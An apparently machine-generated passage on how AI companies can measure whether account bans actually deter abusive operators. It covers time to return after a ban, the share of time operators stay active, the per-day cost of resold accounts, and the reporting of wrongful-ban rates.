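The life-science middleman was back within days of being banned. Investigators could check 7, 30 and 90 days after a ban whether the same operator had returned, and ask platforms whether the fake profiles were still posting. Without the platforms' answer, a ban would count as a success even if the operator had returned undetected or switched to another model.

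The share of time an operator is active depends on how long the company takes to catch them and how long they take to return. If the company catches an operator after seven days and the operator returns three days later, the operator is active 70% of the time. Catching the operator after one day would reduce that to 25%. If detection still took seven days, the company would have to keep the operator out for 21 days to get the same result.

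If companies find linked accounts sooner, account resellers lose their stock faster and should have to charge more. Researchers could track this with regular test purchases, but they would need to buy the same type of account each time and record how long it lasted, since a $5 account that works for a day costs far more per day than a $20 account that works for a month. A lasting rise in the cost per working day would be good evidence that bans were hurting sellers, especially if the price of stolen payment cards and phone verifications hadn't changed.

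Companies should publish these measures together with their rate of wrongful bans. Otherwise, a company could shorten its detection time and raise the price of accounts just by banning customers on weaker evidence.
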